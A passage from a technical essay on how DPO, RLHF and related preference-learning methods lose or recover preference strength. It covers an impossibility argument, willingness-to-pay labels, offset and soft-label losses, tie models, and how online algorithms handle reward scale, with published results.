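3. The algorithm uses only these labels and the set of models it can choose from.
4. Sometimes the available models force a trade-off, with one model better on some prompts and another better on others.
5. Two developers can agree on every label but weigh the prompts differently, so that they prefer different models.
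6. Their datasets are then identical, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both, and this is the wrong model for one of them.
7. Therefore no such algorithm always chooses the best available model.

"Consistent" here means that the developer can compare any two models and that the preferences are transitive, continuous and *independent*. Independence means that if the developer prefers one model to another, mixing both with the same third model in the same proportion doesn't reverse the preference. These axioms imply that each response has a reward and that the best model has the highest total expected reward across prompts. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how the models rank, and neither does adding a constant to the rewards of every response to one prompt. But multiplying the rewards for only one prompt by a positive number can change which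 model is best without changing any ordinal labels.

### How often the trade-offs matter

The argument is valid, but it covers only the worst case and doesn't show how often an algorithm would choose the wrong model. It also depends on the trade-off in step 4. If a model could give the best response to every prompt, a complete ordering of the responses would be enough to find that model. Real models can't do this, because every prompt uses the same parameters and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move.

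Whitfill and Slocum present a DPO run as evidence that real training makes trade-offs. In that run, the loss on 27 of 100 validation pairs ended higher than it began. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, so a higher loss means only that the final margin was negative and the policy's implicit reward ranked the rejected response above the preferred one. The result is therefore equivalent to a ranking accuracy of about 73%, which is ordinary for DPO. Some of the 27 pairs may reflect trade-offs, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because others may have wrong labels or be near-ties that should not be fitted.

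Step 3 allows information from outside the labels. A developer or another language model can often tell from a prompt that a medical answer matters more than a spelling mistake. The theorem shows that this judgement can't be recovered from the wins and losses, but the developer could still add it.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much better one response is than another. Their labellers ranked two responses to a prompt and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one, an amount economists call *willingness to pay*. In some sessions, labellers gave the improvement's value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Unlike points on a rating scale, amounts of money have meaningful ratios, so an improvement worth $5 is worth five times as much as one worth $1.

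Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's public dialogue data. They reported that each comparison took about 6% to 10% longer when they had to enter an amount. In one randomly chosen example with a high value, 6.34, the responses were a full answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value, 0.13, both responses were accurate answers about the nuclear family, but one was more formal and informative.

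To test whether the amounts contained useful information, the researchers trained one policy on them and another on plain wins and losses. The policy trained on amounts predicted willingness to pay on held-out pairs with 56% less squared error. This shows that the amounts aren't just noise, but the comparison favours the policy trained on the same scale as the test. A policy with correct relative strengths on the wrong scale would still have a large squared error. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted differences instead, because it doesn't change when all the predictions double.

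Whitfill and Slocum argue that the distribution of the amounts contradicts the Bradley–Terry model because it has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model describes how choices vary on a given pair, not how differences in reward vary across pairs. A proper test would need many judgements of the same pair, and each pair in the training data has only one labeller.

Stated willingness to pay has its own biases, since the payments were hypothetical and people may name larger amounts when they don't have to pay. However, the researchers cite a review that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. If every labeller overstated every amount by half, the trade-offs would stay the same, but they would change if labellers exaggerated more for improvements that sound important, such as medical corrections.

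Labellers also differ in how much money they have and how freely they imagine spending it. To put the amounts on one scale, the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This would inflate trivial differences for a labeller who saw only trivial pairs. On a small set of shared pairs, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time, so the amounts also reflect the usual disagreements and mistakes. And the theorem is about the developer's priorities, which a labeller's willingness to pay may not match.

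Simpler reports of preference strength have been less useful elsewhere. In MultiPref, a public dataset, four annotators judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with these marks, which raised the score on the RewardBench 2 test by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. Using the agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the marks were noisy and too unevenly distributed to provide many useful contrasts. However, agreement measures how often annotators choose a response, so it still can't distinguish the spelling mistake from the medical one.

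### Training on the amounts

*Cardinal DPO* (CDPO) uses willingness to pay directly. If w is the amount for a pair and m is the usual DPO margin, the loss is

(m − w)²

IPO has the same form as CDPO but gives every pair the same target. Under CDPO, the initial push from a pair with w = 2.9 is about 15 times as strong as from one with w = 0.2. But if a labeller types 60 instead of 6, that pair's initial push becomes ten times as strong. In DPO, no label can have a weight above 1.

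Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the data cover every possible comparison and these amounts equal the true differences in reward, reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to them finds the best available policy. CDPO gives the same policy under DPO's usual assumptions.

The first experiment compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so people could judge each model as a whole. Labellers compared the responses to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay and then chose between the models. CDPO favoured the model they chose in 90% of 401 trials, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, because some ties counted as correct for both. Win-or-loss labels alone were therefore usually enough to pick the right model, even when trade-offs were possible. The researchers had piloted several versions of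 this experiment and expanded one with promising results, which may exaggerate the difference between the methods.

In the second experiment, a reward model supplied the true preferences for UltraFeedback pairs. CDPO was given the exact difference in reward between the two responses, while DPO was told only which one had the higher reward. CDPO improved the average reward of its policy's responses by 50% more than DPO did. It also scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods ranked pairs with small reward differences about equally well, but CDPO ranked pairs with large differences better. The same reward model supplied the differences and scored the results, so the experiment shows how valuable perfect information about preference strength would be.

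The third experiment used the real willingness-to-pay data to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. All figures in the table except those for Arena-Hard show how often each policy favoured the response that labellers preferred in held-out pairs.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
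| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO was no better at choosing the preferred response overall, but it did better on valuable and substantive improvements and worse on style. But the absolute results are poor. Guessing would score about 50% on the unweighted pairs, and both policies lost more than 90% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. The methods differed by less than half a point on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval and on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy.

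The results also depended heavily on β, which is 0.1 in the table. With β = 0.01, the unweighted scores were 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO, and with β = 0.25 both fell to 34%, well below chance. CDPO did better than DPO on the pairs weighted by willingness to pay at all three settings. This supports the direction of the effect, but its size is very uncertain.

### Recovering a scale from wins and losses

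The impossibility theorem treats each label as a fixed fact about the developer's preference. If repeated judgements of the same pair produce different labels, the variation can reveal how strong the preference is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise determine differences in reward, while comparisons without noise determine only the order of the rewards. A rater who never wavered would therefore reveal less about preference strength than one who wavered more on closer pairs. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

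Comparisons of different pairs can be combined. If 73% of raters prefer X to Y and 73% prefer Y to Z, each difference in reward is 1, so X's reward is 2 higher than Z's even if nobody has compared them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs in the data if some set of scores can reproduce them. It also finds that the number of comparisons needed depends on how large the differences are and how well the comparisons connect the responses.

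A model can also learn preference strength from similar pairs with one label each. If it treats alike 400 pairs in which people nearly always prefer the same response, the labels will give a margin of about 2.9, with a standard error of 0.2. For 400 pairs in which people choose one response only slightly more often, the margin will be about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.1. So a dataset can contain information about choice frequency even when no individual label does. But the model has to treat similar pairs alike and not memorise individual labels.

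The resulting reward scale still measures how often people choose one response over another. A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance of winning on every prompt, whatever the stakes. If nearly everyone rejects a response with a spelling mistake in one comparison and a response with dangerous advice in another, the two reward differences will be similar. More data would only make those estimates more precise.

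The scale can even reflect how a developer built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the data pair winners and losers independently for each prompt, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Suppose a strong model writes every winner and a weak model writes every loser. A response that the strong model writes 20 times as often as the weak model does gets a score of ln 20, or about 3.0, even if it is just typical of the strong model's style and only slightly better than the weak model's responses.

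Pooling labels from users with different preferences creates a further problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and ask whether comparisons reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose a user whose utilities for two responses differ by d chooses the better one with probability σ(5d). In one population, 60% of users prefer A by 0.4 and 40% prefer B by 1. B is better on average, by 0.16, but A wins 53% of comparisons because even a strong preference counts for at most one vote. In another population, everyone prefers A by 0.025, and A also wins 53% of comparisons. With one comparison per user, no algorithm can tell these two populations apart.

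Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user gives only one comparison, every method has a worst case of this kind. With a factor of 5, as here, any method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average utility for some populations. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, can do even worse.

Win-or-loss labels can reveal how much better one outcome is than another if people choose between gambles. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average only if the prize is more than 10. Noiseless comparisons of the individual outcomes show only that the prize is better than 0 and the loss is worse, but a choice between the two actions would show whether the prize is more than 10.

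To compare stakes across prompts, a developer could ask whether a labeller would rather correct the spelling mistake for certain or have a 1-in-500 chance of correcting the medical advice. If the labeller is indifferent, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as the spelling correction. The labeller still only picks an option, but the choice involves a trade-off that ordinary preference pairs don't include. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries like these for future work.

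### When grades make a ranking worse

A win-or-loss label leaves out how much better one item was than the other, but discarding that information can produce a more accurate ranking. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compares ranking items by counting wins and losses with ranking them by adding up grades such as "slightly better" or "much better", where losses are negative numbers. In the paper's model, counting is more likely to give the correct order once there are enough comparisons.

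Suppose the better of two items wins 60% of comparisons, and each win is equally likely to be graded 1 or 4. After 100 comparisons, counting wins picks the wrong item about 2% of the time. Adding up the grades picks the wrong item about 4% of the time, because a few grades of 4 for the worse item can outweigh many wins for the better one.

This happens because, in the model, the true difference between two items affects which one wins but, for a given winner, doesn't affect how likely each grade is. Removing the grades therefore removes only noise. The proof wouldn't apply if raters gave higher grades to larger differences. It also covers only simple addition, so a method that learned how much weight to give the grades might do better.

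Xu and colleagues found the same advantage in real film ratings from MovieLens. For pairs of popular films, they added up either the differences between each user's two ratings or just the signs of those differences, then used the total to predict which film other users would prefer. The signs predicted significantly better. But a method scores well on this test by agreeing with as many users as possible. If 60 users slightly prefer one film and 40 strongly prefer the other, counting wins will predict more users' choices, even though the film with fewer supporters may have the higher average rating.

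The result is therefore compatible with the impossibility theorem. Win-or-loss labels may be the best way to recover a ranking when grades are noisy, but a ranking isn't enough to decide between a medical correction and two stylistic ones. The experiment gives developers a reason to check that grades reflect real differences before training on them.

### New responses without new information about strength

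The impossibility theorem covers RLHF as well as DPO, because both learn from the same kind of label. In the earlier example, two developers agree on every label, but one values the medical correction at 100 and the other at 0.3. A reward model can't add information about preferences that its labels lack, so under the same training conditions, online training will produce the same policy for both developers, however many responses it samples.

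New human labels don't solve this if they are also choices between two responses to the same prompt, because the theorem holds for any number of labels. Repeated judgements could show how often people choose each response, but not how much is at stake. An online method would need a different kind of feedback, such as amounts, choices between gambles or a measure of the harm a wrong answer causes.

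Online methods also differ in whether they keep the preference strengths that a reward model infers. In PPO, a 3-point gap between two responses' reward scores affects training more than a 0.2-point gap. Online DPO uses the scores only to choose a winner and a loser, so both gaps produce the same label.

Training can discard preference strength even when the labels record it. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), preference datasets increasingly record several levels of preference, but methods built for win-or-loss labels largely ignore them. A developer with such a dataset can recover some of the missing strength by changing the loss function, without collecting new labels.

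## Ways to put preference strength back

A developer who knows how strong each preference was can use that information in the loss, in the labels or in the choice of pairs. The earlier landslide and near-tie, where raters split 95–5 and 55–45, show how these methods differ. Suppose each pair has one label, the more popular response won both times, and annotators graded the landslide "much better" (counted as 3) and the near-tie "slightly better" (counted as 1). Ordinary DPO ignores these grades and starts both pairs at a weight of 0.5.

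### Demanding a larger margin

For Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The developers used these grades to train the reward model. Their loss subtracts an offset k, which is larger for stronger preferences, from the difference in reward:

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − k )

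The same change works for DPO, where the loss becomes −log σ(m − k) and a pair's weight becomes σ(k − m). With offsets of 3 and 1, the landslide starts with a weight of 0.95 and the near-tie with 0.73. The weights move further apart as training continues, and once both margins reach 3, they are 0.50 and 0.12.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores as the offset. If the difference is g, the pair's gradient weight is g / (g + e^m), where m is the implicit reward margin, which starts at 0. Differences of 3 and 1 give initial weights of 0.75 and 0.50, so the near-tie trains exactly as in plain DPO. A difference below 1 makes the offset negative. At 0.1, the initial weight is only 0.09, so the logarithm nearly removes very close pairs from training.

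The tests of the offset used small, older models. One trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, the offset cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to the offset version's result. On summaries, the offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons with DPO at five levels of sampling randomness. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above half.

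### Counting strong preferences more

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the offset with a simpler method that multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade k, giving −k log σ(m). With this loss, the landslide starts with a weight of 1.5 and the near-tie with 0.5. Whenever their margins are equal, the landslide has three times the near-tie's weight, as if it appeared three times in the dataset.

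The two methods also differ when the policy treats many similar pairs alike. Suppose annotators give every near-tie label a grade of 1, and in the landslide they give the 95 majority labels a 3 and the 5 contrary labels a 1. Plain DPO's best margins are 2.9 for the landslide and 0.2 for the near-tie. Multiplying by the grade raises the landslide's margin to 4.0 and leaves the near-tie's at 0.2, whereas the offset raises them to 5.9 and 0.37. The offset nearly doubles the near-tie's margin because the loss requires a lead of 1 for whichever response won.

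Wang and colleagues tested the losses on about 6,800 graded pairs, using Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better response higher.

| Test | Ordinary loss | Offset | Multiplied by grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reward model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| RewardBench, reward model first trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| MT-Bench, policy after DPO | 8.66 | 8.58 | 8.74 |
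| AlpacaEval 2.0, policy after DPO | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| Arena-Hard, policy after DPO | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |

Multiplying by the grade helped the reward models in both comparisons. For the DPO policies, the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard were well within the margin of error. The offset may have helped less because its size is arbitrary. The best reward model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an offset of 3 is small on that scale.

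### Soft labels and score differences

A soft label replaces the grade with a probability p, here 0.95 for the landslide and 0.55 for the near-tie. Conservative DPO can use each pair's p instead of one flip rate for the whole dataset. Training then stops raising the margins at 2.9 and 0.2, respectively.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, replace each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities. This simplifies to multiplying the margin by 2p − 1:

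−log σ( (2p − 1) · m )

The factor is 0.9 for the landslide, 0.1 for the near-tie and 0 for an exact tie. This geometric version starts with the same weights as conservative DPO, but it never lowers a margin that has grown too large.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) first train a reward model, then fit the policy's margin m to the difference d between the reward model's scores for the two responses, using the loss (m − d)². If the reward model has learned the raters' choice frequencies, d is again 2.9 and 0.2.

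The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up. A negative number means that it pushes the margin down.

| Loss | Landslide, margin 0 | Near-tie, margin 0 | Landslide, margin 2 | Near-tie, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Offset of 3 or 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Multiplied by grade | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Soft label, conservative | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
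| Soft label, geometric | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Fit to score difference | 5.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | −3.6 |

Training on other pairs can raise the near-tie's margin to 2. Only conservative DPO and the fit to score differences then bring it back down.

Furuta and colleagues argue that this correction can be harmful. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its most likely response was a poor response common in the training data. Plain and geometric DPO favoured better responses. However, the RLHF objective also keeps a policy close to common responses, so a smaller β might have solved the problem. In their language-model experiments, where Google's PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels, geometric averaging helped most when most labels showed only moderate confidence. Conservative DPO did poorly on such data, although DP3O, which uses the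 same form of loss, improved on plain DPO.

The geometric factor has the same effect as a smaller β for that pair. With β = 0.1, the landslide pair trains as if β were 0.09 and the near-tie as if β were 0.01. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also scales each update. In training runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but stayed close to zero when β was very small.

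Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that learning on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.006, the near-tie's margin before multiplication by β never changes, while the landslide's reaches 29. With a tolerance of 0.0006, close to the estimate for these runs, the near-tie's margin reaches 275 and the landslide's only 56. If this simplified rule holds, geometric soft labels suppress near-ties only when training stops early enough.

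Fisch and colleagues also address errors in the reward model by training against several plausible reward models and maximising the improvement under the least favourable one. Their policies performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The method doesn't need a human label for every pair, because the reward model can score any two responses.

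### Explicit ties

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* couldn't declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely for small differences. The sign of each grade showed which response the annotator preferred. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero and another 10% whose grades were too far apart.

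If three annotators labelled each pair and we kept only the unanimous pairs, we would keep the near-tie 26% of the time and the landslide 86% of the time. When we kept the near-tie, its label would still favour the less popular response about a third of the time. This filter removes a lot of noise, but it also removes the evidence that some responses are about equally good, so the loss no longer keeps their margins small.

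A loss with an explicit tie category could use that evidence. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, relate their method to a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model by Rao and Kupper. It adds a threshold h, so that for a difference in reward d,

P(A wins) = σ(d − h), P(B wins) = σ(−d − h)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With h = 0.5, the landslide produces a tie 5% of the time and the near-tie 24%. The loss on a recorded tie is lowest at a margin of zero. The loss on a win is −log σ(m − h), which is the offset loss with the same offset for every pair. PLC-DPO also has a tie loss, but it infers ties from the policy's margins instead of asking annotators.

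### Adjusting the margin for uncertainty

Khorasani and colleagues start from the idea that choices are noisier on some prompts than on others, for instance because the request is unclear. They give each prompt a scale q between ½ and 2. In their more successful version, the loss is

−log σ( (m − τk) / q )

where k is the grade and τ sets the size of the offsets. A large q makes the loss less sensitive to how far the margin is from its offset. With τ = 1 and q = 1, the initial weights are the same as with ordinary offsets, 0.95 for the landslide and 0.73 for the near-tie. With q = 2 they fall to 0.41 and 0.31, and with q = ½ they rise to 2.0 and 1.8. The scale can therefore change a pair's influence much more than its grade does.

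Most prompts have only one pair, which is too few to estimate q for each prompt separately. The researchers divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. They compare each policy's margins on the group left out of its training with the offsets. A small network then learns to predict q from features of the prompt, and it assigns larger values to the kinds of prompt where the margins fell short of the offsets. The shortfall could reflect noisy annotation, but also a difficult task or some other error by the auxiliary policies.

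The best version also divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. The table gives win rates against DPO on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, a larger human-graded dataset, with a reward model as judge. SimPO is a DPO variant that also adjusts for length but uses neither the grades nor a reference model.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Offset equal to τk | 50.6% | 54.8% |
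| Logarithmic offset | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Offset and learned scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Offset and length adjustment | – | 56.6% |
| Offset, length adjustment and learned scale | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |

Offsets alone made little difference. On the larger model, the learned scale added one point without the length adjustment and almost nine with it. The full method also had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, at 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for DPO. The exact differences are uncertain because each policy was trained with only one random seed and some competing methods weren't retuned.

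Win rates are also a poor test of preference strength because they count slight and large improvements equally. The average reward score measures the size of the improvement. On the larger model, offsets alone scored 0.3 points higher than DPO, and the full method scored 1.8 points higher than DPO.

### Keeping only large gaps

A developer can also remove near-ties and train on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO, without changing those pairs' weights.

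*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative form of DPO. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o scored them and one of its own from 0 to 6. The chosen response needed a score of at least 5, and the rejected one had to score lower by a minimum gap. In theory, the method should use soft labels, but the gap filter is meant to keep only pairs whose soft label would be close to 1, so that ordinary labels are a good approximation.

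| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 31.7% before training, so even the smallest set produced a clear gain. In this setup, removing almost 99% of the pairs did no visible harm. But the experiment doesn't show that the large gaps were responsible, because the researchers didn't test a random sample of 1,815 pairs, which might have worked as well. They also didn't include a run without a filter, although the method's inventors had found that filtering helped.

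Training on fewer pairs also meant fewer updates. With batches of 32, one pass through 1,815 pairs takes only 57 updates, not counting pairs reused from earlier rounds. Shorter training could have offset any benefit from cleaner pairs. Each result comes from one 2024 run, and GPT-4o both scored the training responses and judged the results. The narrow range of win rates therefore doesn't show that the choice of gap is unimportant.

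### Where the strength figures come from

These methods use different figures, which may not measure the same thing. Human grades come closest to strength as the annotators see it. But counting "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1 assumes that the first preference is three times as strong as the second, which the annotators were not asked to confirm. With willingness-to-pay labels, annotators give that ratio directly.

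Grades are also noisy. Agreement between annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering raised this to 0.88, partly by removing pairs the annotators disagreed about. Rating each response separately and subtracting the scores would lose some small preferences, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

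AI ratings are cheaper, but they include the rating model's own biases. Tsai and colleagues always placed GPT-4o's response last in the list it scored, so any bias towards the last position would always have affected that response. They also required a smaller gap when the policy's response scored higher than GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own writing highly.

A reward model trained only on wins and losses estimates how often people would choose a response, so a policy fitted to its score differences may give a spelling correction as much weight as a medical one. Soft labels based on the share of raters who chose each response have the same limit.

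### What online algorithms do with reward size

The choice of algorithm determines whether online training keeps the preference strengths that a reward model infers. Suppose the policy generates two responses to each of two prompts. The reward model scores the responses to the first prompt at 9 and 1, and the responses to the second at 5.1 and 5.0. Many algorithms turn scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a response is than a baseline.

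| Algorithm | Scores of 9 and 1 | Scores of 5.1 and 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus the group's average | ±4 | ±0.05 |
| Score minus the average of the other responses | ±8 | ±0.1 |
| GRPO, original version | ±1 | ±1 |
| Online DPO | One win | One win |
| Fit to score differences | Target margin of 8 | Target margin of 0.1 |

GRPO originally divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 4 and 0.05. The first gap is 80 times as large as the second, but after division both have the same influence. In a larger group, this division preserves which responses are far above or below the average, but it removes the difference in scale between prompts. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number would keep the ratio at 80.

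Online DPO records which response won, but not by how much. In the version that Tsai and colleagues used, each round's starting policy also becomes the new reference model. This resets every margin to zero, so each round begins by giving clear wins and near-ties equal weight. An online algorithm can avoid this by fitting the score differences between responses. Fisch and colleagues point out that REBEL, an online method that does this, uses the same kind of loss as theirs.

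Discarding the scale can be reasonable when it has no reliable meaning. Wang and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry reward score is meaningful only relative to scores for other responses to the same prompt. If a reward model spreads its scores more widely on some prompts, raw advantages give those prompts too much influence. But when the responses are almost equal, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of their scores amplifies whatever small error decided their order.

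There is little direct evidence about how much this matters. Wang and colleagues trained policies online with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that in their version subtracts the average score of the other responses. Arena-Hard scores were about 53% for their DPO policies, 58.6% for PPO and 85.0% for REINFORCE. Neither online method divides by each group's standard deviation, so something else must explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's learned baseline was less accurate. The DPO runs also used different responses and a different source of feedback from the online runs, whose reward model had also learned from separate helpfulness ratings.

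In a more direct test, the iterative DPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues, soft labels did slightly better than ordinary ones, by 1.6 points. This suggests that recovering preference strength can help online training too, but a single gain of this size is weak evidence.

### Whether new pairs become near-ties

Discarding reward size would matter more if the policy's responses became more alike in quality as it improved. Tsai and colleagues required the scores in a pair to differ by at least 2, or by at least 1 when the policy's response beat GPT-4o's. For Mistral 7B, the number of pairs that met their score requirements fell from 63,978 to 50,911 and then 27,261 over successive rounds.

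Most of this decline came from pairs that included a response by GPT-4o. The number of pairs in which Mistral had written both responses rose from about 19,100 to 24,900, then fell to 18,400. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported figures imply that this number fell from about 21,500 to 14,100 and then to 7,700. The Llama result fits the idea that on-policy pairs become near-ties, but the Mistral result doesn't clearly support it.

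Each round also used different prompts, so later prompts may have been harder or produced less varied answers. In the Llama run, GPT-4o's average rating of its own responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the three rounds, even though GPT-4o was not being trained. This could reflect harder prompts, or stricter scoring once the competing responses had improved. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to sample from successive versions of the policy on the same prompts and rate each response independently.
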